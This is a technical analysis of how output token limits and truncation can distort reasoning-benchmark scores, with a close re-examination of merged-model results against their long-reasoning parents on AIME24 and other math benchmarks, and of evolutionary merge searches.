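The same cutoff therefore raises the score by 7 points under one rule and lowers it by 17 under the other. More than half of the dropped responses were correct.

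On a true-or-false test, truncation can be hard to notice because a model may default to one of the two answers. In *Less Is More*, Cázares (2026) tested models on a competition task in algebra. The models had to decide whether one equation implies another for every binary operation (a rule that combines two elements into one). A single counterexample disproves the implication.

Following the prompt, the model first looked for a simple feature of the first equation that would settle the question as true, then searched for counterexamples. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Gemma 4 31B answered "true" to every problem and scored 50%. With 8,192 tokens, it scored 85%, getting 90% of the true cases and 80% of the false ones right. Cázares explains that at the lower limit the model ran out of tokens during the search and defaulted to the verdict from the first step.

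The truncated responses were all marked correct on the true cases and incorrect on the false ones, so truncation looked like a bias towards "true". Someone who saw only the 50% score could easily conclude that the model was guessing.

The evidence for the size of this effect is weak. Cázares tested Gemma on only 20 problems with one prompt, so 85% means 17 correct answers, with a 95% interval of roughly 64 to 95%. The default verdict also depends on the order of steps in that prompt. Cázares found that Gemma also almost always answered "true" when a provider suppressed its reasoning altogether, so a default answer can have causes other than a token limit.

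Cázares also tried several limits with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. At 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, truncation caused every error. Reasoning errors first appeared at 4,096 tokens, and Cázares adopted that limit for the model's main tests. But reasoning errors can appear while truncation is still causing others, so those scores could still be below the plateau.

### Cutting each model to a fraction of its usual length

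In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) scaled the limit to each model instead of using a common one. They measured how many tokens GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 used without a limit, then allowed each model 10, 30, 50 or 70% of its own number. They did this separately for several styles of response, including ordinary step-by-step reasoning, reasoning only in code, and answering without explicit reasoning.

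On AIME problems, Grok 4.1 scored 83% with ordinary reasoning at 10% of its usual length, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored zero. At 70%, Grok scored 97%. Su and colleagues don't give the number of problems, but their percentages are consistent with a set of 30. With so few problems, the gap between Grok and the other two models at 10% is still unlikely to be chance, but smaller gaps could be.

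It is unclear why Grok lost so little, and Su and colleagues leave the question to future work. Grok may be able to compress its reasoning, or the limit may not have applied to all of that reasoning. Guedes de Souza and Panisson left dedicated reasoning models out of their sweep because a limit on visible output may not restrict hidden reasoning.

They also found that some models scored higher with no explicit reasoning than with reasoning that the limit cut short. When each method was limited to half its usual length, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% with direct answers and 17% with ordinary reasoning. At 30% of the usual length, it scored 47% and 7%. At the tightest limit, Gemini 3 Flash scored 67% with direct answers and 17% with ordinary reasoning.

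The results from Su and colleagues don't establish their suggestion that incomplete reasoning misleads the models, because ordinary truncation would produce the same pattern. Nie and colleagues ran a better test, which let the model answer after its reasoning was cut off. They gave Qwen3-8B the first 256 tokens of its own reasoning on each GSM8K problem, then allowed up to 256 more for an answer with long reasoning turned off. It scored 67.6%, compared with 87.0% when it answered without the partial reasoning.

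Unfinished reasoning lowered accuracy in that test, but it may not have misled the model. The two stages together averaged 263 tokens, which leaves only about eight for the answer, so the model may have done worse because it stated a result immediately instead of completing the calculation.

### Current models and changing rankings

Since models lose different amounts of accuracy at the same token limit, changing the limit can reverse their ranking. In Guedes de Souza and Panisson's sweep, Llama-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B on GSM8K by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS led by about 95% to 78% at 4,096. On GPQA-Diamond, the smallest of the four models ranked first at 512 tokens, with 21.2%, but Llama-3.3 70B had overtaken it by 1,024.

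The highest limit tested, 4,096 tokens, was still too low for some comparisons. At that limit, 59.7% of Qwen3-32B's GPQA-Diamond responses were cut off, compared with 0.5% of Llama-3.3 70B's. On MATH500, GPT-OSS led overall, but Qwen3-32B led on the problems that all four models finished. GPT-OSS probably led overall because it finished more often. But the problems that all four models finished exclude those on which Qwen3-32B was cut off, so they don't show which model would lead with a higher limit.

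Much higher limits can change rankings too. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) tested large open models on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition. Qwen3-235B stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss models did worse than Qwen3-235B at shorter lengths but overtook it at longer ones, and their scores were still rising at their highest limits.

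For *agents*, which work through a task in many steps, testers often cap the total tokens per task instead of the length of one response. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised this cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on two sets of software tasks improved by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, performance improved by about 22% with a total of up to 5 million tokens. Part of these gains may come from retrying after failures, so they aren't directly comparable with truncation loss in a single response.

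The plateau can also move as models improve, so a limit that was high enough for one generation may be too low for the next. In cybersecurity tests, AISI found that many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, newer models have productively used token totals 10 to 50 times larger.

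## Did merged models beat their parents because the parents were cut off?

Much of the evidence that merging can make a reasoning model both briefer and more accurate comes from two papers, Wu et al. and Yao et al. Both merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-7B and tested under a limit of about 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-7B, the long-reasoning parent, averaged 54.5% over six benchmarks.

Wu and colleagues' best merge, made with Sens-Merging, averaged 56.4%. Sens-Merging measures how sensitive a model's output is to changes in each layer and sets the merge weights accordingly. Yao and colleagues' best merge, ACM-TIES, averaged 55.8%. Their activation-based method, ACM, keeps more of the long-reasoning parent's weights in the layers where the two parents' internal signals differ most. Both merges' outputs were about half as long as the long-reasoning parent's.

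Truncation probably contributed to these gains, but the published figures can't show how much. Chance and differences in test software could also account for them, because both gains come entirely from the 30 problems of AIME24.

### The average without AIME24

The table splits each average into AIME24 and the plain mean of the other five benchmarks. AIM-TIES is another activation-based merge. For the DPO row, Wu and colleagues trained the parent directly to prefer short answers instead of merging it.

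| Model | Other five benchmarks | AIME24 | All six | Average tokens on AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-reasoning parent | 60.8% | 23.3% | 54.5% | 8,675 |
| Sens-Merging | 60.3% | 36.7% | 56.4% | 3,246 |
| ACM-TIES | 60.3% | 33.3% | 55.8% | 3,076 |
| AIM-TIES | 60.7% | 26.7% | 55.0% | 3,266 |
| DPO | 60.0% | 40.0% | 56.7% | 7,030 |

When AIME24 is excluded from the average, the parent scores higher than every merge in both papers' tables for this model size. Its lead over the best merges is half a point or less, so those merges still save a great deal of computation with little loss of accuracy.

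The results change slightly if we count problems solved instead of averaging percentages, because College Math and GSM8K make up three quarters of the 5,584 problems in the other five benchmarks. ACM-TIES solved about 10 more problems than the parent, and Sens-Merging solved about 7 fewer. AIM-TIES solved about 49 more, or 0.9 percentage points, mostly on College Math.

The merges did better than the parent on GSM8K, Minerva Math and College Math, but worse on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. On OlympiadBench, ACM-TIES scored 4.6 points below the parent and Sens-Merging scored 6.0 below. The parent's responses there averaged 5,794 tokens, the longest outside AIME24, so the token limit probably lowered the parent's score more than the merges' scores. In that case, the merges' true deficit is larger than the measured one. It would be odd for a merge to lose problem-solving ability on olympiad problems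 but gain a lot of it on AIME24, which is at least as hard for these models.

### How many of the parent's responses ran out of tokens?

Neither paper gives a truncation rate, but we can estimate one by assuming an average length for the responses that finished. If finished responses average m tokens and a share ρ of responses reaches the limit B, then the overall average is (1 − ρ)m + ρB, and so

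ρ = (average length − m) ÷ (B − m)

The parent averaged 8,675 tokens on AIME24. Taking "10K" to mean 10,240 tokens gives these estimates:

| Assumed average of finished responses | Estimated truncation rate | Truncated responses out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 75% | 22 or 23 |
| 5,000 tokens | 70% | 21 |
| 6,000 tokens | 63% | 19 |
| 7,000 tokens | 52% | 15 or 16 |

A limit of exactly 10,000 tokens would raise each estimate by about three or four points. Finished responses can't average much below 4,000 tokens, because the parent solved seven problems and so presumably finished at least seven responses. They could average above 7,000, but then hardly any of them would have been short. A truncation rate between a half and three quarters therefore seems likely.

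A few correct answers among those responses would have changed the result. With three more AIME24 problems solved, the parent's six-benchmark average would pass that of ACM-TIES, and with four it would pass that of Sens-Merging.

The DPO row fits this explanation. Training for brevity shortened the model's AIME24 responses by only 19%, but the model solved 12 problems, compared with its parent's 7. If finished responses averaged 5,000 tokens for both models, the limit cut off about 12 of the DPO model's responses and 21 of the parent's. The DPO model's average on the other five benchmarks fell slightly, as the merged models' averages did.

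But finishing more often wasn't enough to guarantee a high score. The task arithmetic merge in Wu and colleagues' table averaged 3,595 tokens on AIME24, far below the limit, and solved only six problems. Across the ten merges in that table, those with shorter AIME24 responses don't consistently score higher.

### The parent's score with more tokens

DeepSeek reported an AIME24 score of 55.5% for this parent, more than twice the 23.3% that Wu and colleagues measured. DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, the documentation for a similar model, reports that the parent scored 51.3% in a retest.

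The tests differ in more than the token limit. DeepSeek and Hugging Face both sampled with a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 95%, and DeepSeek averaged over 64 responses per problem. Wu and colleagues don't state a temperature. If they used greedy decoding, some of the parent's responses may have been stuck in loops, which a higher limit wouldn't have fixed. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), whose tests include the same parent, notes that temperature and top-p can change results significantly. Truncation may therefore not account for all of the 32-point gap between 23.3% and 55.5%.

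Neither paper tested its merges at 32,768 tokens, so we don't know how much their scores would rise at that limit. Average response length gives only a loose upper bound on how many responses were cut off, so up to 32% of Sens-Merging's AIME24 responses could have hit the limit. If its finished responses averaged 2,500 tokens, about three were cut off. Even if all three had been correct, it would have scored 46.7%, below both of the parent's long-limit scores. If finished responses averaged 2,000 tokens, four or five were cut off, and its best possible score would be about the same as the parent's.

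### What chance can do with 30 problems

For a model with success probability p on problems of this kind, the standard error of a score on n problems is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

AIME24 has 30 problems, so the standard error is 7.7 points for the parent's score of 23.3% and 8.8 points for Sens-Merging's 36.7%. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 11.7 points, only slightly less than the measured difference of 13.3. AIME24 is a sixth of the overall average, so it alone adds a standard error of about 2 points to the comparison of averages, in which Sens-Merging's reported gain was 1.9 points.

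Both models faced the same problems, so a fairer test looks only at problems that one model solved and the other didn't. The most favourable case for Sens-Merging is that it solved everything the parent solved, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, each of those four problems would be equally likely to favour either one, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. For ACM-TIES, which solved three more than the parent, the chance is one in four. If the parent solved any problems that the merged model missed, the same totals would be weaker evidence.

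Sens-Merging was also the best of ten merges, which makes a lucky score more likely. The ten merges' AIME24 scores ranged from 20.0% to 36.7%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8 points among ten equally good models with independent scores, so these results give little reason to rank any merge above the others.

In Yao and colleagues' results for the same two parents, Sens-Merging solved 9 AIME24 problems instead of 11. Its overall average was 55.0% instead of 56.4%, so its lead over the parent was 0.5 points instead of 1.9. The two papers share several authors and use the same limits, so results from even closely matched tests can differ by about as much as the gains they report.

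Yao and colleagues say they averaged five runs with different random seeds. Averaging five runs on 30 problems allows scores in steps of 0.67 points, but every AIME24 score in their tables is a multiple of 3.33 points, or one problem in 30. They may have used greedy decoding and got the same marks in all five runs, in which case averaging did not reduce the error. The parent's row matches Wu and colleagues' in every score and average length, so it probably comes from the same run.

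### Later tests of the same parent

Two later papers tested this parent and found much higher AIME24 scores. In *Multi-objective Evolutionary Merging Enables Efficient Reasoning Models*, Iacobelli, Minut and colleagues (2026) re-ran the parent and several published merging methods to compare them with merges found by their own automatic search. They used greedy decoding and a limit of 10,240 tokens. In *Outlier Matters*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same pair of parents but don't state a token limit. The table gives the parent's accuracy, with average tokens in brackets.

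| Benchmark | Wu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Iacobelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.3% (1,062) | 89.5% (1,050) | 89.9% (1,794) |
| MATH500 | 87.4% (2,826) | 87.8% (2,901) | 86.4% (3,505) |
| Minerva Math | 36.4% (3,056) | 36.0% (3,169) | 42.6% (4,737) |
| OlympiadBench | 51.0% (5,794) | 48.3% (5,781) | 47.7% (6,187) |
| College Math | 39.8% (2,462) | 45.0% (2,456) | 45.4% (3,171) |
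| AIME24 | 23.3% (8,675) | 43.3% (7,547) | 43.3% (7,892) |
| Average score | 54.5% | 58.3% | 59.2% |

The parent solved 13 AIME24 problems (43.3%) in each of the later tests, compared with 7 in the first. If Wu and colleagues had also measured that score, the parent's overall average would have been 57.9%, above both Sens-Merging and ACM-TIES.

This is evidence that the limit was not the only cause of the 23.3% score, since Iacobelli and colleagues used nearly the same limit. But the same limit can cut off more responses in one test set-up than in another, and the parent's AIME24 responses were shorter in both later tests. If finished responses again averaged 5,000 tokens, about 17 responses were cut off in Iacobelli and colleagues' test, rather than 21. The parent would then have finished about 13 and got nearly all of them right, so most of its failures would have been unfinished responses.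 That fits its higher scores at 32,768 tokens.

The College Math scores suggest that test software matters too. Wu et al. and Zhu et al. measured almost the same average length, yet their scores differ by 5.2 points. With 2,818 problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in prompts or in how the software extracted and compared answers seem more plausible.

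In Iacobelli and colleagues' re-run, ACM-TIES averaged 52.3%, 6.9 points below the parent. Yao and colleagues had measured it at 1.3 points above the parent. The difference changed by 8.2 points because the parent averaged 4.7 points higher in the re-run and the merge averaged 3.5 points lower.

The merge's GSM8K accuracy fell from 92.2% to 86.1% in the re-run, and a token limit can't easily explain this because its responses averaged only 379 tokens. The drop is also about five times the standard error of the difference. Iacobelli and colleagues may not have reproduced the original merge exactly. ACM starts from a model that another method has already merged, and in their tests the choice of starting merge changed the final average by up to 5.6 points. The re-run is therefore stronger evidence against the parent's original score than against the original ACM-TIES model.

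ACM-TA, which combines ACM with task arithmetic, did better in the re-run. It averaged 57.9%, still 1.3 points below the parent, but without AIME24 it led the parent by 63.5% to 62.4%. Zhu and colleagues' best merge likewise trailed the parent by 0.9 points with AIME24 and led by 0.9 without it. AIME24 made the merges look worse than the parent in these later papers, whereas it had made them look better in the earlier ones.

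Truncation could also partly explain these leads on the other five benchmarks. In the re-run, ACM-TA beat the parent by 4.1 points on College Math and wrote 927 tokens per response, compared with the parent's 3,171. Up to 31% of the parent's responses on that benchmark could have hit the limit, so truncation could account for the whole lead.

### Gains that truncation explains less well

Some gains at other model sizes are more likely to be real. At 1.5 billion weights, Yao and colleagues' ACM-TIES merge beat its parent by 2.3 points overall, even though it solved only three AIME24 problems and the parent solved six. Without AIME24, it led by almost 5 points.

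Minerva Math contributed most to that lead, and the small parent's responses there averaged 6,374 tokens, so truncation could be responsible. But Iacobelli and colleagues' re-run makes this less likely. The same parent averaged only 3,015 tokens on Minerva Math in their test, so fewer of its responses should have been cut off. If truncation had produced most of ACM-TA's lead over this parent, the lead should have shrunk, but it grew from 10.2 points to 13.3. Other differences between the tests could have hidden a smaller truncation effect, and some of the gain may come from answers the marking program can read more easily.

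Wu and colleagues' 14-billion-weight Sens-Merging model produced 17% more text than its parent on GSM8K and solved about 30 more problems, scoring 94.2% against 91.9%. Shorter answers therefore can't explain its higher score. In Yao and colleagues' table, Sens-Merging again beat the parent on GSM8K, with 94.8%, but scored lower on MATH500 and AIME24.

Yao and colleagues also tested the 14-billion-weight models on HumanEval Pro, a coding benchmark on which the parent averaged 230 tokens. With a 10,240-token limit, an average that low means truncation could have lowered the parent's score by at most 2.2 points. ACM-TA scored 64.6% to the parent's 61.0%, so at least 1.4 points of the 3.6-point gain must have some other cause. But HumanEval Pro has only 164 problems, so the whole gain amounts to six problems and could easily be chance.

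Wu and colleagues also merged larger models, with 32 billion weights, by plain averaging. The merged model solved 20 AIME24 problems and its long-reasoning parent solved 18. The merged model's responses were 3% shorter, at 6,967 tokens against 7,194. Because the lengths were so close, the two-problem lead looks more like chance than an effect of the token limit.

### How one parent score reaches other papers

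Later work still uses the 23.3% score as a baseline. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* introduced FIM-Merging, which sets merge weights without sample text. The paper takes its baseline scores from Yao and colleagues, whose row for the parent matches Wu and colleagues'. The parent's score in all three papers therefore rests on the same seven correct answers.

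Copying baselines saves computation and is reasonable if every relevant setting is the same. The FIM-Merging paper says the conditions were identical but doesn't state its token limit. Its best 7-billion-weight merge, FIM-TIES, averages 56.6% over the six benchmarks, 2.1 points above the copied parent score. Without AIME24, most of that lead remains (62.6% against 60.8%), so this gain doesn't depend on the parent's seven correct answers there. But the comparison is still between a new run and an old one, and the College Math results show how far scores can differ between test set-ups.

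The choice of baseline matters even more for the smaller models. FIM-TIES averages 47.3% at 1.5 billion weights. The parent scores 41.0% according to Yao and colleagues, 45.5% according to Iacobelli and colleagues, and 47.3% according to Yu and colleagues. The merge therefore gains 6.3 points, 1.8 points or nothing, depending on which parent score it is compared with.

The FIM-Merging paper makes another uneven comparison on AIME24. With a single greedy response per problem, FIM-TIES scores 26.7% in one table and 23.3% in another, below ACM-TIES at 33.3%. With a majority vote over 16 sampled responses, it reaches 36.7%, which the paper presents as surpassing the single-response score of ACM-TIES. Voting uses up to 16 times as many tokens per problem. It can also reduce truncation loss, because the majority answer can still be correct when some responses don't finish. A fair comparison would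 use majority voting for ACM-TIES and the parent as well.

Yu and colleagues show results for 7-billion-parameter models on three benchmarks, GSM8K, MATH500 and OlympiadBench, and their baseline scores match Zhu and colleagues' to the last digit. Yu and colleagues describe their averages as covering all six benchmarks, but the figures equal the means of these three. AIME24 therefore does not contribute to their best merge's reported lead over the parent, 76.9% to 75.2%.

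Their headline accuracy gain of over 4% is relative to ACM-TIES, not the parent. At 1.5 billion weights, their best merge beat the parent by 1.5 points and shortened responses by 59.7%. The 93.1% reduction in response length came from a different merge setting, where accuracy fell almost to the short-answer parent's level.

### What the papers report about their limits

The table lists the settings that a reader would need in order to judge truncation in the 7-billion-weight results.

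| Paper | Token limit for the long-reasoning parent | Decoding | Parent's AIME24 score | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 10K | Not stated | 23.3% | Not reported |
| Yao and colleagues | 10K | Not stated; five random seeds | 23.3% | Not reported |
| Zhu and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | 43.3% | Not reported |
| FIM-Merging | Not stated | Greedy for the main results | 23.3%, copied | Not reported |
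| Iacobelli and colleagues | 10,240 | Greedy | 43.3% | Not reported |
| Yu and colleagues | Not stated | Greedy | Not shown | Not reported |

Three of the six papers state a token limit, and none reports how many responses reached it. Iacobelli and colleagues, who are the most explicit, tested every merged model under the same settings as the long-reasoning parent so that any change in accuracy or length could be attributed solely to merging. Equal settings rule out differences in prompts, decoding and marking, but truncation could still explain a change in accuracy, because the merged models may finish within the 10,240-token limit more often than the parent.

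## What happens when a search selects merges by a length-limited score?

Most of the merges discussed so far came from recipes that researchers fixed before testing. Some researchers instead let a program try many merges and keep the ones that score highest. If those scores come from a test with a token limit, the limit can affect both which merge the program keeps and how that merge compares with its parent.

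### How an evolutionary search works

*Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The program picks several merge settings at random, such as merge weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and builds a candidate model from each. It runs every candidate on a fixed set of problems to get its *fitness score*, usually its accuracy. It then selects high-scoring candidates and varies their settings to make new ones. For example, it might combine weights of 0.3 and 0.5 into 0.33 and 0.47 (crossover), then change 0.33 to 0.35 (mutation). It tests the new candidates in the same way and repeats the cycle for a set number of generations.

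Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach for language models in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*. They merged a Japanese model with two English mathematics models, each with 7 billion weights. Their search tried 1,000 candidates on 1,069 GSM8K problems translated into Japanese and kept the most accurate one. On 250 separate problems, that merge scored 52.0%, compared with 30.0% for the best of the three source models. Common open-source merging software now includes the approach, according to Sakana AI's *Evolutionary Model Merge* (2024).

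An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. A candidate could therefore score higher by doing better mathematics or by reasoning in Japanese more reliably. Akiba and colleagues found both kinds of improvement in a larger merge, made by stacking layers from two models. On some of the problems newly counted as correct, the mathematics model had already reasoned correctly, but in English. A token limit adds a similar second condition, since the model must also finish its answer within the limit.

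The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists dependence on the quality of the fitness score as a limitation of all search-based merging. It is hard to check how a token limit affected the early searches, because neither Akiba and colleagues nor Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, state one when describing their evaluations. *MERGE³* reduced the computation enough for the method to run on a single consumer graphics card. The limit probably mattered little in both cases, because none of the source models was a long-reasoning model and the problems were at school level.

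Mencattini and colleagues tested whether their merges had improved only by fitting the prompt template. They ran the same search on an Italian model merged with itself, and accuracy fell, which they took as evidence that the other merges had gained real mathematical skill. But a model merged with itself can't pick up a clearer answer format or a briefer style from a second model, so this test would miss gains of that kind.

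### Searching for accuracy and brevity together

Iacobelli and colleagues' method, Evo-L2S, applies evolutionary search to long-to-short merging. They merged Qwen short-answer models with DeepSeek reasoning models at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In the main version, each candidate is a single number, the merge weight. They also tried TIES and a weighted sum whose weights need not add up to one, but the plain weighted average gave the most robust results.

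The search uses a standard algorithm called NSGA-II, which treats high accuracy and a short average response as separate goals. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. Suppose candidate A solves 30 of 50 problems with 1,500 tokens per response, B solves 30 with 1,200, and C solves 33 with 1,800. B dominates A, but neither B nor C dominates the other. The candidates that no other dominates form the *Pareto front*, from which a user can choose a preferred balance of accuracy and length.

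NSGA-II starts with 20 random candidates. In each generation, it creates new candidates, pools them with the old ones and keeps 20. It takes the Pareto front first, then the front of the remaining candidates, and so on. If the last front has more candidates than there are places left, it favours those that differ most from their neighbours, which keeps a spread of lengths. After 10 generations, the search has tested roughly 200 candidates, all on the same 50 problems from MATH, the large collection from which MATH500 comes.

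Iacobelli and colleagues ran their final tests under the 10,240-token limit, but the April 2026 version of their paper doesn't give the limit used during the search. A lower limit would have reduced computation, but it would also have made truncation affect the choice of merges more, and the final tests wouldn't reveal this.

That version reported responses over 50% shorter at all three sizes, with accuracy preserved or improved. At 14 billion weights, however, the most accurate merge from the two-goal search lost 3 points of accuracy and shortened responses by only 12.5%. In the abstract for the COLM 2026 conference, Iacobelli and colleagues limit the claim to the two smaller sizes and add that how much responses can be shortened depends on how compressible the reasoning model is.

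### What the accuracy-only search chose

Evo-L2S rewards short responses directly, so short responses from the merges it selects are not evidence that the token limit influenced the search. Iacobelli and colleagues also ran a search that ranked candidates by accuracy alone. The table compares the merge that search chose with its long-reasoning parent in the final tests.

| Model size | Average response length | Accuracy, six benchmarks | Accuracy without AIME24 | Accuracy on MATH500 |
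|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | −38% | +3.4 points | +4.6 | +4.4 |
| 7 billion | −39% | 0.0 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| 14 billion | −10% | −2.1 | +0.1 | +2.8 |

The search shortened responses at every model size without any instruction to do so, as we would expect if the token limit had favoured brief candidates. The chosen merges also gained accuracy at every size on MATH500, whose problems most resemble those used to rank candidates. The parents' responses on MATH500 were long enough on average that truncation could account for the whole gain at each size.

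But a search with no token limit would probably have shortened responses too. It draws merge weights at random between 0 and 1, so practically every candidate contains some of the short-answer parent, and adding some of that parent usually makes responses shorter. The winner will therefore probably give shorter responses than the long-reasoning parent. It may also have won because averaging improved its problem-solving, as averaging improved Wortsman and colleagues' image models.

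The 14-billion-weight result doesn't settle whether truncation influenced the search. The long-reasoning parent averaged 3,184 tokens on MATH500, between the averages of the two smaller parents, so there is no obvious reason for the limit to have affected it much less. Yet the search chose a merge that behaved much more like this parent. One possible reason is that the short-answer parent at this size was a general Qwen model, while the smaller ones were mathematics models. Moving the merge towards the general model may have lost more accuracy than finishing earlier could recover. Or truncation may have had little influence at any size.

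The 2.1-point fall at this size comes entirely from AIME24, where the merge solved 10 problems and its parent solved 14.

### Could truncation explain the gain at 1.5 billion weights?

The most impressive result from the two-goal search is a 1.5-billion-parameter merge that scored 49.7% on the six benchmarks, 4.2 points above its parent, with responses 55% shorter. The share of the parent's responses that the token limit cut off is at most their average length divided by the limit, and this bound also limits how much of the gain truncation could explain.

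| Benchmark | Parent's average tokens | Merge's average tokens | Ceiling on parent's truncation rate | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 629 | 426 | 6.1% | +5.9 points |
| College Math | 1,777 | 949 | 17.3% | +4.9 |
| MATH500 | 2,570 | 1,368 | 25.1% | +6.6 |
| Minerva Math | 3,015 | 1,168 | 29.4% | +12.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 5,814 | 2,427 | 56.8% | +4.4 |
| AIME24 | 8,433 | 3,593 | 82.4% | −10.0 |

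Every gain is below its ceiling, so the averages alone can't rule out truncation on any benchmark. On GSM8K, though, the gain is so close to the ceiling that truncation is very unlikely to explain all of it. The parent could have reached a truncation rate of 6.1% only if all its other responses were empty. If its finished responses averaged 300 tokens, then

(629 − 300) ÷ (10,240 − 300) = 3.3%

of its responses hit the limit. Even if every one of those would have been correct, at least 2.6 points of the gain would need another explanation. If finished responses averaged only 110 tokens, as the short-answer parent's did, the unexplained part would still be 0.8 points.

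The rest of the merge's lead could come from better problem-solving or from the parent doing unusually badly in this test. Yu and colleagues measured 82.4% on GSM8K for the same parent, with 2,123 tokens per response, compared with Iacobelli and colleagues' 79.0% and 629 tokens. On MATH500, they measured 77.9% instead of 73.0%, again with much longer responses. Against Yu and colleagues' scores, the merge's lead would shrink from 5.9 points to 2.5 on GSM8K and from 6.6 to 1.7 on MATH500. These smaller leads aren't necessarily more accurate, because the two groups' test software may differ. But the differences between the two groups' results show that the parent's score can move by several points for reasons other than running out of tokens.

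Minerva Math accounts for about half of the 4.2-point average gain, and the search explains little of that half. All twelve merges that Iacobelli and colleagues list at this size beat the parent on Minerva Math, by 7 to 13 points. They include a merge that a third search chose purely for short responses, which scored 10 points below the parent on MATH500, and a task arithmetic merge that gained 7 points although it wrote only 12% fewer tokens than the parent. Gains in such different merges suggest a problem specific to the parent on this benchmark, perhaps answers that the marking program couldn't read. Truncation could still have contributed.

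### The losses on AIME24

If truncation produced most of the gains, they should be largest where the parent runs out of tokens most often. The table shows no such pattern. OlympiadBench has the second-highest ceiling but the smallest gain, and AIME24 has the highest ceiling but a loss of 10 points.

The 7-billion-weight merge that Iacobelli and colleagues highlight also scored 10 points below its parent on AIME24, where it averaged 4,948 tokens and its parent 7,892. In both cases, the merge probably lost fewer correct answers to the token limit than its parent did. If so, the measured comparison favored the merge, and its plateau accuracy on AIME24 must be more than 10 points below the parent's.

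Each loss is only three problems, so either could easily be chance. The wider results make that less likely. Iacobelli and colleagues list 38 merges across the three model sizes, including fixed recipes and all their searches, and every one scored lower on AIME24 than its long-reasoning parent. Merges of the same size share a parent, so the 38 comparisons aren't independent, and one lucky parent score would make every merge of that size look worse. But the pattern held for three different parents. Merging probably does reduce ability somewhat on the hardest problems, and a token limit would hide part of that loss.

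Truncation may still matter on the easier benchmarks. A merge can keep nearly all of its parent's ability on moderately hard problems and score higher there by finishing more often, while losing so much ability on AIME24 that finishing more often doesn't help. The 7-billion-weight merge fits this description. It gained 5.2 points on OlympiadBench, where its parent averaged 6,187 tokens and up to 60% of the parent's responses could have hit the limit.

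### Loops under greedy decoding

A merge could also score higher because it gets stuck repeating itself less often. Pipis and colleagues found that greedy decoding, which Iacobelli and colleagues used in their final tests, makes these loops more likely. A looping response uses all 10,240 tokens and normally scores zero. A search that tests candidates the same way would therefore reward less looping through both higher accuracy and a shorter average response.

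Iacobelli and colleagues don't report loops, but some of their average lengths are hard to explain without them. Their 1.5-billion-weight task arithmetic merge averaged 1,219 tokens on GSM8K, although its parents averaged 629 and 110. A plain average of the same parents' weights produced responses with a mean length of 533 tokens. If most of the task arithmetic merge's responses were about that long, around 7% must have run to the limit. On school-level problems, responses that long are more likely to be loops than unfinished work.

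The 7-billion-weight parent may have looped as well. It averaged 1,794 tokens on GSM8K, compared with the 1,062 that Wu and colleagues measured for the same model. If its finished responses averaged 1,000 tokens, about 9% of the total hit the limit. The highlighted merge averaged only 384 tokens on this benchmark and scored 2.5 points higher, so fewer loops could explain its whole gain.

A gain from looping less might disappear at the temperature DeepSeek recommends for the parent. Merging can apparently introduce loops too, so a search may succeed partly by avoiding the merge weights that cause them.

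The GSM8K calculation for the 1.5-billion-weight parent already includes looping responses, because they count towards the share that hit the limit. Neither loops nor truncation is likely to explain all of that gain.

### Picking the best of many candidates

Any search that keeps the highest of many scores will tend to keep a lucky one. For a candidate that solves half of the problems in a 50-problem test, the standard error is about 7 points. Suppose N candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, with standard error s. The highest score will then exceed that candidate's true accuracy by about

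c × s

where c is about 1.9 for 20 candidates, 2.7 for 200 and 3.2 for 1,000. The best of 200 candidates on 50 problems would look about 19 points better than it is. For Akiba and colleagues' 1,000 candidates and 1,069 problems, the figure would be about 5 points.

The true excess is certainly smaller. All candidates are tested on the same problems, and merges with weights of 0.50 and 0.51 will give many of the same answers, so 200 candidates provide far fewer than 200 independent chances. Still, the winner's fitness score is too high to report as its accuracy.

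Akiba and colleagues avoided that mistake by testing their chosen merge on problems that the search hadn't used. They also predicted that an automated project that kept merging top models from a public leaderboard would produce models that overfit the leaderboard's tests. Iacobelli and colleagues likewise report results from full benchmarks rather than from the 50 search problems. MATH500 is a possible exception, since they don't say whether they kept its problems out of the search. They also ran the full tests before choosing which merge to highlight, but this made little difference for the models with 1.5 billion weights, where the two most accurate merges scored 50.1% and 49.7%.

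Testing the winner on fresh problems corrects its score but can't recover a better candidate that the search discarded. Mencattini and colleagues measured something close to this loss by running searches of 175 candidates each, with different numbers of Japanese GSM8K problems in the fitness test, and testing the winners on the remaining problems. The winner scored 34% when the search used 20 problems, 38% with 30 or 50, and 42% with 100. Luck had more influence on the choice when the search used fewer problems.

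Akiba and colleagues' model scored 49% in the same comparison, but its search had tried far more candidates. The search had also used most of the GSM8K problems on which Mencattini and colleagues later tested the model, though in a different translation. The model's lead may therefore be partly inflated in the same way, but probably not by much, since it had scored 52% on problems not used in the search.

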